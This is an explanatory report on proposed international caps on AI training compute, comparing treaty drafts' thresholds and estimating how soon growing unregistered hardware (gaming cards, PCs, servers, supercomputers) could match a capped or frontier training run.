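# How long a cap on AI training compute stays meaningful as uncovered hardware grows

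## What a training-compute cap covers and what it leaves out

A training-compute cap is a treaty limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Most people who propose a cap want to stop developers from building an AI that nobody could control. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialized chips made by a handful of companies, so inspectors could in principle register those chips and check what their owners run on them. Covered compute is the chips that a treaty registers and monitors, and uncovered compute is all other hardware that could train a model, such as gaming graphics cards and old servers. Manufacturers keep improving uncovered hardware too, so a cap that works at first may not work ten years later.

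No agreement in force in December 2026 caps AI training compute. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits training. At the UN General Assembly in September, Trump also rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

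The caps therefore exist only as researchers' proposals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It contains a full treaty text with commentary.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

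A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed as the number of these operations it does per second. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model, so it equals speed multiplied by time.

Because chips differ so much in speed, proposals often state capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, the common AI data-center chip of 2023 to 2025. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, with each number stored in 16 bits. At full speed, 16 H100s do about 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP a day, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 117 days at full speed.

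Training runs don't keep chips at full speed. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips achieve half their theoretical output, but also that the developer stores numbers in 8 bits, which doubles an H100's speed. The two adjustments cancel, so the answer is again 7.3 days. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". A treaty also needs a rule for counting operations, because a chip's speed depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues propose counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

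### Why the proposals limit compute

A limit on what a model can do would be more direct than a limit on training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why its example agreement limits compute instead. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it is trained, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins and is unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident. Outsiders who monitor the chips can check the total. More training compute has also generally meant a more capable model, so the total gives some indication of the danger.

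Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capability, because a developer with better data or algorithms gets a more capable model from the same FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers the link between compute and capability reasonably good, and expects it to be tighter if a treaty also restricts research on algorithms, as its own draft does. Developers can also improve a model with further training after the main run, or by using more compute each time it answers a question, and researchers understand less well how compute affects capability in those cases. Some details of how to count training compute are also unsettled.

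Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model. Scaling laws are fitted curves that predict how a model's error in predicting text falls as training compute rises. But a given error rate doesn't translate directly into real-world ability, and the curves assume fixed algorithms and data. The institute's team therefore describes its own cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. The team deliberately chose a low number, and accepts that too low a cap would mean losing a great deal of useful AI.

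### The lines in the most detailed proposal

Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that runs inspections. Under their draft's cap, no one in a member state may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal under supervision. The member state must report the run before it starts and provide all the training code, access to the training data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, and they check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval or report.

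Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The term normally means training done after a model's main training run, for example to teach it to follow instructions, but the draft also applies it to any training of a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A treaty can't recall those files. Under the limit, people could keep using and adjusting the old models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

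The technical body could also grant exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and some of this work could exceed the cap under supervision.

These numbers are below the compute developers were already using when the team chose them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. The team went this low partly because it expected a treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, and the compute needed for a given capability falls in the meantime.

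The draft limits unregistered hardware as well as training runs. Any set of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, the cluster threshold, would have to be registered and monitored. Member states would have 120 days to find every such cluster and move it into a declared facility, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Smaller sets could stay where they are without monitoring, as long as their owners did not combine them, network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

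The owner of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring line in a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues call this only "somewhat impractical", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. Faster chips would not by themselves shorten the two years, because the hardware threshold is set by total computing capacity, so fewer of them would fit under it. But they would make 16 H100-equivalents cheaper, so more people would own that much.

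### Caps in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four give numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025, which are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the plan in *How to not build AGI* by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The other four deal with verification and leave the number open.

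The table gives the thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The H100-equivalent figures are the speeds divided by 9.89 × 10^14. The last column is the cap divided by the cluster threshold, assuming the chips run continuously at full speed.

| Proposal | Cap on training (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from (FLOP) | Ban on speeds above | Cluster threshold | Time to reach the cap at the cluster threshold |
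|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100) | 317 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000) | 32 years |

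The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of training above its lower threshold, while the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would require a license above theirs. Only the Scher draft sets a numerical threshold for post-training. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a license for any change that makes a model more capable.

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand. As the last column shows, a single cluster just under the threshold comes closest to breaking the strictest cap, because Scher and colleagues set that cap so low. The looser caps are harder for such a cluster to reach, but they allow models trained with a thousand times more compute, which their proponents would have to show are safe. The licensing lines are easier to reach than the caps. A cluster at Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days, and one at Miotti's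 in a little over three years.

### Where covered hardware ends

Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their comparison to AI accelerators, which are chips designed for AI. They leave consumer graphics cards and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, to further research, and exclude older chips that lack built-in security features. They warn that better hardware, and training methods that need less communication between machines, could let people do the same training on consumer cards and scattered equipment.

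A treaty with that scope would not cover gaming and workstation graphics cards, laptops, phones, game consoles, the CPUs in ordinary servers, older accelerators, or scientific supercomputers that use general-purpose processors. People could own these machines without breaking any registration rule. Concealed compute, by contrast, consists of accelerators that a government or company should have declared but didn't, so inspectors would have to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge from public evidence that inspectors could still find most undisguised facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, but would have much more trouble below that size.

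The draft by Scher and colleagues draws a different boundary, and an imprecise one. It defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, but it also includes graphics processors, with no exception for gaming, and neural processing units, the small AI circuits in many phones and laptops. It also covers hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. A later annex would have to make the definition more precise. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely mainly on total computing power. Owners would have to put chips under monitoring if the chips could train or run AI models and together exceeded 16 H100-equivalents.

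On that reading, one gaming card in a bedroom is uncovered because it is small, while several hundred of the same cards in one hall are a covered cluster. Memory counts as well as speed. A set of chips with more than 1,280 GB in total, the memory of 16 H100s at 80 GB each, crosses the line however slow the chips are. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB, so an owner could keep at most 40 of them together without registering. The team notes that nobody would cross the threshold with a few old consoles at home.

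Whether a treaty covers all supercomputers can depend on its wording. Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, but a treaty that registered only AI accelerators could leave out supercomputers that run on general-purpose processors. Each of these is a large amount of computing power under one owner, unlike the same capacity spread over a million laptops.

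Whether controls would cover single desktop machines is also disputed. One drafter expects the desktop graphics cards that Nvidia sells for AI work to count as AI chips and be controlled, because they often perform within a factor of three of data-center chips. The same drafter doubts that an H100 is even ten times better than the best consumer cards, and guesses that it is between 3 and 300 times better than most laptops, though no good published work supports that range. The drafter thinks banning the top consumer cards would be tolerable, but banning ordinary laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The drafter holds these opinions loosely, and the drafters largely leave the question to the technical body.

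How the technical body classifies chips would also determine which hardware can keep growing in number. Under the draft, member states could trade non-AI chips with one another without restriction, but would track AI chips from the factory to a declared facility. The coalition's governing council could limit how many AI chips manufacturers make in a year, but not how many non-AI chips.

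## Choosing what to compare and writing the formula

Hardware outside the treaty keeps growing, so one day it could match a training run that the treaty limits. The date depends on whose hardware one counts and which training run one compares it with. These choices can move the date by decades, even with the same data.

### Whose hardware to count

The largest figure is the world's whole uncovered stock, the combined speed of every gaming card, server and old accelerator outside the treaty. Nobody could train a model on all of it, because millions of people own it and use it for other things. It is still useful as a ceiling, because if all these machines together could not match a given run, no single developer could match it with uncovered hardware.

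A more realistic measure is how much hardware one state or developer could gather. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see a well-resourced state as the likely cheat and warn that its chips would not need to be in one building. A developer could split a run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 data centers with 5,000 each, and a state could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. Gaming cards might one day be pooled in a similar way, as cryptocurrency miners already pool their machines, though Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large pool.

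The smallest figure is a single cluster just under the registration threshold, which is 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Its owner breaks no registration rule and needs nobody's help. Because the treaty sets the threshold in H100-equivalents, this figure does not grow as hardware improves.

A treaty would cover most AI chips, but figures for them still show how much the choice of what to compare matters. At the end of 2025, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centers had about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. In 100 days at full speed, the world's chips would do about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, one of the largest data centers about 2.6 × 10^27, and a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents about 1.4 × 10^23.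 The world total is about a million times the cluster's. Uncovered hardware has many more owners than AI chips do, so one developer's share of it would probably be smaller.

### Which training run to compare with

One possible target is the cap itself, which is 10^24 FLOP in the Scher draft. Once a developer could do that much computation on uncovered hardware, inspectors who watched only registered chips could no longer be sure that everyone was under the cap.

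The other target is the largest model anyone trained before the treaty took effect. The Scher draft lets people keep using old models, so a secret run just over the cap might produce a worse model than the ones they already had.

The choice between these targets depends on what the treaty is for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes two possible aims. Someone worried about job losses might want nobody ever to train a model better than the existing ones, which makes the largest existing model the natural target. The institute itself mainly wants to prevent superintelligence. It hopes the dangerous level is higher than the best existing model but does not know how much higher, so for this aim the largest existing model is a cautious stand-in for an unknown and probably larger number.

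As of late 2026, the largest known training run produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts it at nearly 10^27 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. These are estimates, because the big AI companies do not publish the details of their training. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra came from its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. That fits the estimate, since 100,000 H100s could do 10^27 FLOP in about four months and Astra's chips are newer and faster.

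In September, Epoch AI still listed a different model, xAI's Grok 4, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two candidates differ by a factor of two, which has little effect on the crossing date.

Astra, the largest existing model, took about 1,000 times the compute that the Scher draft would allow and about 100 times the cap proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. It is roughly level with the 10^27 FLOP caps of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre. Since Astra's compute can be far above a cap, anyone who gives a crossing date has to say whether it refers to the cap or to Astra.

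The record will probably not last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there are plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Musk's next model, Grok 5, could have 6 trillion or even 10 trillion parameters, but it had not come out by early December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for the two years a treaty might take to come into force, the largest run before the freeze would be around 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Uncovered hardware would then need longer to catch up, but only because the world would already have much more powerful models.

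These figures may also understate the compute needed to build such a model from scratch. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, "training compute" means the final training run and excludes the experiments that come before it, which a developer without a tested recipe would also need compute for. A developer who already had the weights of a strong model might need much less compute, because they could start from those weights.

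### The formula

Start with the largest run that one developer could do today. The installed stock is the total FLOP/s of the hardware in use. The usable fraction is the part of that theoretical output that the developer could turn into training. Multiply the two to get the developer's speed, then multiply by the running time in seconds:

R0 = stock × usable fraction × running time

Epoch AI multiplies speed by training time for Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers that simulates proteins. At its peak the network ran at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network that could train at that speed for 100 days would do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 times the cap in the Scher draft but only about 2% of Astra's total.

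The stock grows over time. Let g be the factor by which it multiplies each year, so that g = 1.3 means growth of 30%. If the usable fraction and the running time stay the same, the largest possible run after t years is

R(t) = R0 × g^t

Algorithms also improve. Let a be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. If a = 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today takes 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. A run of R FLOP in year t therefore gives a model that would take R × a^t FLOP with today's algorithms. The largest possible run in year t is equivalent to R0 × (g × a)^t FLOP with today's algorithms.

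The crossing date is the year in which this equals C, the compute of the run one is comparing with:

R0 × (g × a)^t = C

Divide both sides by R0 and take logarithms, and the number of years until the crossing date is

t = ln(C/R0) / (ln g + ln a)

If R0 is already larger than C, t is negative, so the crossing date has passed. If neither the hardware nor the algorithms improve, the denominator is zero and a developer who starts below C never reaches it.

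Suppose a developer could do 10^23 FLOP today. This is an invented number, chosen only to show how the formula works. For the yearly rates, take the estimates that Scher and Thiergart cite, which are about 1.3 for the computing power a dollar buys and about 3 for algorithms, and assume that the uncovered stock also grows by a factor of 1.3. The formula then gives these waiting times:

| Compute compared with | Hardware growth only | Hardware growth and algorithmic progress |
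|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the cap in the Scher draft) | 8.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^27 FLOP (about the size of GPT-6 Astra) | 35 years | 6.8 years |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of C/R0, large errors in either number move the date only a little when growth is fast. If Astra took half as much compute as Bhatia's estimate, the 6.8 years would become 6.3. When growth is slow, the same error moves the date more, and the 35 years would become about 32. The growth rates matter much more, since leaving out algorithmic progress multiplies every waiting time in the table by about five.

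The formula assumes that g and a stay constant, which is less plausible over longer periods. It also holds the running time fixed. A developer willing to run twice as long gets the same benefit as one with twice the hardware, so any projection needs a stated running time. The year t is when the run could start, so a run that takes a year would produce its model a year later.

Without a treaty, the target C would also grow, and the denominator would shrink by the logarithm of C's yearly growth factor. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for decentralized training, in which people pool computers over the internet. The compute of those projects had grown about 20-fold a year and that of the largest AI companies about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held,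 although it doubted that they would. The formula gives the same answer for a gap of about 2,000-fold. Under a treaty, legal runs stop growing at the cap, so the gap closes faster.

### When to include algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress belongs in the formula when the target is a fixed capability, such as a model as good as GPT-6 Astra. Each year, more uncovered hardware is available and a developer needs less of it to reach that target. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. A rough comparison of real models also suggests that training has become more efficient. Bhatia puts the training compute of GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first ChatGPT, at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, which was near the front of the field three years later, took only about one and a half times as much.

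Algorithmic progress cancels out when the target is whatever a law-abiding developer can train at the cap in the same year, because better algorithms help that developer just as much as the one on uncovered hardware. If both use the same methods, the secret run needs 10^24 FLOP to match a legal run of 10^24 FLOP, whether in 2027 or 2040. In this case a = 1, so ln a is zero and only hardware growth remains.

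In the table, the invented developer needs 8.8 years to match a legal run at the cap but only 6.8 years to match Astra, which took 1,000 times as much compute, because legal runs keep improving while Astra stays fixed. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match Astra after about 6.3 years, even without any uncovered hardware. A cap that never changes therefore can't hold capability at a fixed level while algorithms improve freely.

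The Scher draft's restrictions on algorithm research would change how the formula applies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the approved list of techniques to contain only algorithms that existed before the agreement, so a legal run at the cap would stay about as capable as it was on the first day. Any new algorithm that a cheat found would then count in full toward matching that run. But the restrictions should slow the discovery of new algorithms, so *a* would be lower than it is today. The institute is also betting that secret research would not let anyone build a superintelligence with less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts.

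In general, *a* should be the progress available to the developer on uncovered hardware divided by the progress available to the legal developer. If everyone publishes their methods, the ratio is 1. If legal developers improved their methods and kept them secret, the ratio would fall below 1, and the developer on uncovered hardware would need more than 10^24 FLOP to match them.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a "performance effect": whoever has the most compute tends to have the most capable AI, even when everyone's algorithms improve. A government that only cares about who is ahead may therefore only need to watch the largest developers. A cap removes much of that protection, because the largest legal developers can no longer stay ahead by training bigger models.

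### One cluster just under the threshold

For a single small cluster, the training time is the total compute divided by the cluster's daily compute. Sixteen H100s do about 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP a day at full speed, so 10^24 FLOP takes them about 730 days. The institute notes that this would be longer than any training run so far and that someone might detect it.

The answer is the same in any year, because owners may keep fewer chips without registering as chips get faster. An owner whose chips are four times as fast as an H100 may keep only four of them, so g = 1 for this cluster.

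Better algorithms don't change the 730 days either, but they let the owner train a more capable model in that time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 730 days to train when the treaty starts would take about 240 days one year later and about 80 days two years later. Matching Astra on this cluster would take about 2,000 years with today's algorithms. After a little over six years of progress at that rate, it would take 730 days.

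Cheaper hardware only increases the number of people who can own such a cluster. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by a factor of 1.3 a year, the price of 16 H100-equivalents will fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $50,000 in 2034, before inflation, and inspectors will have many more owners to worry about.

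## Estimating today's uncovered compute and how fast it grows

The formula requires the current amount of uncovered hardware and the factor by which it grows each year. Analysts count gaming cards and laptops in units sold, not FLOP/s. Converting units to FLOP/s requires assumptions about how long the machines stay in use and how fast the average one is. Small changes in either assumption can change the estimate by tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

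### The starting stock

Under the assumptions below, the world's uncovered hardware totals about 27 million H100-equivalents, or 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 10 million to 70 million. Most of it is theoretical peak speed, and a single developer could use only a small part of it for training.

| Hardware | Published starting point | Low (millions of H100-equivalents) | Middle | High |
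|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 44.8 million cards shipped in 2025 | 4 | 11 | 30 |
| Laptops, other PCs and phones | 61.4 million PC processors shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| Server CPUs | Measured speed of the CPUs in Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Supercomputers | 19.57 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the world's 500 fastest listed machines | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
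| Older accelerators | 3 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to mid-2024 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 10 | 27 | 70 |

Each middle figure is the geometric mean of the low and high figures, so the high is the same multiple of the middle as the middle is of the low. In the row for older accelerators, the middle is instead the published number.

The count of graphics cards comes from *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) by Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market. The row assumes that 2025 was a typical year for shipments and that cards last three to six years, the lifespan that Epoch AI considers likely for Nvidia's data-center chips. This gives 134 to 269 million cards in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. Most gamers own something cheaper or older, so the row assumes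 that the average card is between a tenth and a third as fast as a high-end one. If every card were high-end, the high figure would be about 89 million H100 equivalents instead of 30 million.

*PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports shipments of 61.4 million PC processors in one quarter. At that rate, three to six years of shipments would come to 740 million to 1.5 billion PCs. One drafter of the treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most laptops. The row assumes 100 to 300 times, because most PCs have only the modest graphics unit built into the processor. It also assumes that the world's phones, which are slower but more numerous, add as much compute as its PCs. This is the least certain of the large rows.

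Server CPUs matter much less. The Fugaku supercomputer has about 159,000 CPUs and no accelerators, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that it reached 2.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a test that mixes number formats. That is about 1/80 of an H100 per CPU. Fugaku's CPUs were unusually good at arithmetic for their time, so the row assumes that a server CPU has between 1/300 and 1/80 of an H100's speed. The number of server CPUs in use, 50 to 200 million, is a guess. Even if the row's middle figure were ten times too low, correcting it would raise the total by only about a fifth.

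The supercomputer estimate starts from TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest known machines. The November 2026 total was 19.57 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian trade publication ServerNews. TOP500 measures speed with 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses shorter numbers that chips can process faster. The leading machines on the mixed-format test ran between 3.6 and 24.4 times as fast on it as on the 64-bit test, and the row applies those two factors to the whole list.

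The list is incomplete because countries choose which machines to submit. According to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, China's entries fell far short of what it had. In June a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the list in first place. On the other hand, 291 of the 500 machines in November used accelerators, so a treaty that registers accelerators would cover many of them.

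LineShine is a reason to pay attention to even the smallest row in the table. Its listing includes processors but no separate accelerators, so a treaty that registered only accelerators might leave it out. On the mixed-format test it reached 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about as much as 8,000 H100s. If it could train at that speed, it would reach the Scher draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours.

Older accelerators count as uncovered only if a treaty exempts them, for example because they lack built-in security features. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 3 million H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and mid-2024. The low figure assumes that owners have retired two-thirds of these chips, and the high figure assumes that the exemption applies to all chips sold before 2025.

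Graphics cards, PCs and phones make up about 86% of the middle total. The high total is seven times the low one, a wide range but not unusual for such estimates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows a factor of ten in either direction for the world's available computing power.

### How it compares with AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that data-center AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022. Epoch AI finds that the combined speed of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

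Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, has newer figures. It estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were already running in data centers. The middle estimate of 27 million for uncovered hardware is about a third more than the 20 million sold. (About 3 million H100-equivalents of older accelerators are in both totals.)

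That lead is probably gone by now. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and if it grows at a similar rate in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, buyers will have about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. That is more than twice the middle estimate for uncovered hardware. Without a treaty, uncovered hardware would fall further behind every year. But a treaty that restricted AI chip production would slow the growth of covered hardware, and the uncovered stock could start to catch up.

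The two totals also use slightly different measures of speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, while the Scher draft's H100-equivalents use 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI says the choice rarely matters, because chips usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Its sales estimates for individual chips typically span about a factor of two, a much narrower range than for uncovered hardware. Chip companies report their revenue, but no comparable source exists for the average speed of a phone.

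### A rule for how the stock grows

Each year, owners throw away old machines and buy new ones, so

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + spending × price-performance

Spending is what buyers pay for new hardware in a year, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance is the number of FLOP/s a dollar buys. A buyer who spends $1 billion on hardware that delivers 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar adds 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

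AI chips show how the rule works when spending rises. In Epoch AI's data, spending on the chips it tracks rose 1.63-fold, from about $120 billion in 2024 to about $196 billion in 2025. A dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more speed than one spent in 2024. By the rule, buyers should have added 1.63 × 1.91 = 3.1 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI's May newsletter put the actual growth at 2.7-fold. Chips take months to install, which could explain part of the difference. The two figures rest on overlapping sales data, so their rough agreement tests the arithmetic more than the estimates.

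Spending on uncovered hardware is much steadier. If it stays flat, the compute bought each year grows only because each dollar buys more, by a factor of p per year. If machines last five years, the stock is the sum of the last five years' purchases. Moving that window forward a year makes each purchase in the sum p times as large, so in the long run the stock also grows by a factor of p per year, the rate at which price-performance improves.

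A stock can take years to settle into that rate. Suppose it starts at 100 units, owners retire 15% of it each year, and they buy 20 units in the first year. If spending stays flat and price-performance rises by 35% a year, the stock grows by only 5% in the first year, because most of the purchases replace retired machines. It grows by 25% in the fifth year and 32% in the eighth, then approaches 35%. If spending also grew by a factor of s a year, the stock would eventually grow by a factor of s × p a year. With spending rising 10% a year, that factor would be about 1.49 instead of 1.35.

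### How fast price-performance improves

Published estimates of growth in the FLOP/s a dollar buys range from about 32% to 49% a year. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. They found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years (about 32% a year) for graphics chips in general, and about every 2.1 years (39% a year) for the ones machine-learning researchers typically used. Epoch AI's newer estimate for AI chips, which covers 2023 to 2025, is 49% a year, with a likely range from 36% to 66%.

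One reason for the gap is that the newer estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, whereas a list of models counts a card that hardly anyone bought as much as a bestseller. The weighted figure describes what the average dollar bought, so it jumps when buyers switch to a new generation. Price-performance rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one such jump are a weak basis for a ten-year projection.

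The prices Epoch AI uses are another reason. It uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, but roughly what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers for theirs. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the speed per dollar of an H100. Outside buyers would pay more, so as these chips take a larger share of spending, the average looks better than it would for those buyers.

The growth rate of computing speed per dollar also depends on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit speed and counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures several formats separately. For Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, it found that speed doubled every 1.43 years with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with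 32-bit numbers, while prices doubled about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every 2.0 years with 16-bit numbers and every 2.5 years with 32-bit numbers. These doubling times are close to the older estimates, despite the different data.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also show how much estimates of progress depend on the choice of chips. Some earlier studies found 16-bit progress 26 to 37 percentage points a year slower than theirs, partly because those studies gave a lot of weight to chips that few people used. Nvidia's "Huang's law" overstates progress by comparing older chips using 16-bit numbers with newer ones using 4-bit numbers, and shows nearly twice the progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

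For uncovered hardware, 32% and 39% are better guides than 49%, because gamers can't buy Blackwell data-center chips or Google's TPUs at those prices. A growth factor of 1.35 a year lies between them, but it may be too high for AI training, which needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. Memory size and bandwidth on Nvidia's data-center chips grew only about 23% a year, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

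### The 2026 slump in graphics cards

Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Gamers were apparently buying early because they expected prices to rise. Shipments then fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter, a quarter in which they rose by an average of 13.6% over the past decade.

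The main cause is expensive memory. Peddie (2026) explains in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* that AI data centers have absorbed a growing share of the world's memory manufacturing capacity, so card makers pay more for memory chips and pass the cost on to buyers. Makers may also stop increasing the memory on each card, which would make new cards less useful for training even if their arithmetic kept getting faster.

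TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new supercomputers on its November list, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026) links this to AI data centers' demand for new hardware. The list's total speed still rose by 31% in a year, from 14.99 to 19.57 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but without one machine, LineShine, the rise would have been about 16%.

Jon Peddie Research expects yearly shipments of graphics cards to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028, an average decline of 9.1% a year. Makers shipped about 35.5 million cards in the first nine months of 2026, so the full year will probably match or beat 2025. Shipments would then have to fall by about 15% in both 2027 and 2028 to reach 33.6 million.

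If the forecast is right and each year's cards are 1.35 times as fast as the previous year's, the computing power that new cards add still grows by a factor of 0.909 × 1.35 = 1.23 a year. Growth would be the same if buyers spent a fixed amount each year and card prices rose 10% a year, because each dollar would then buy 1.35 ÷ 1.10 = 1.23 times as much speed as the year before.

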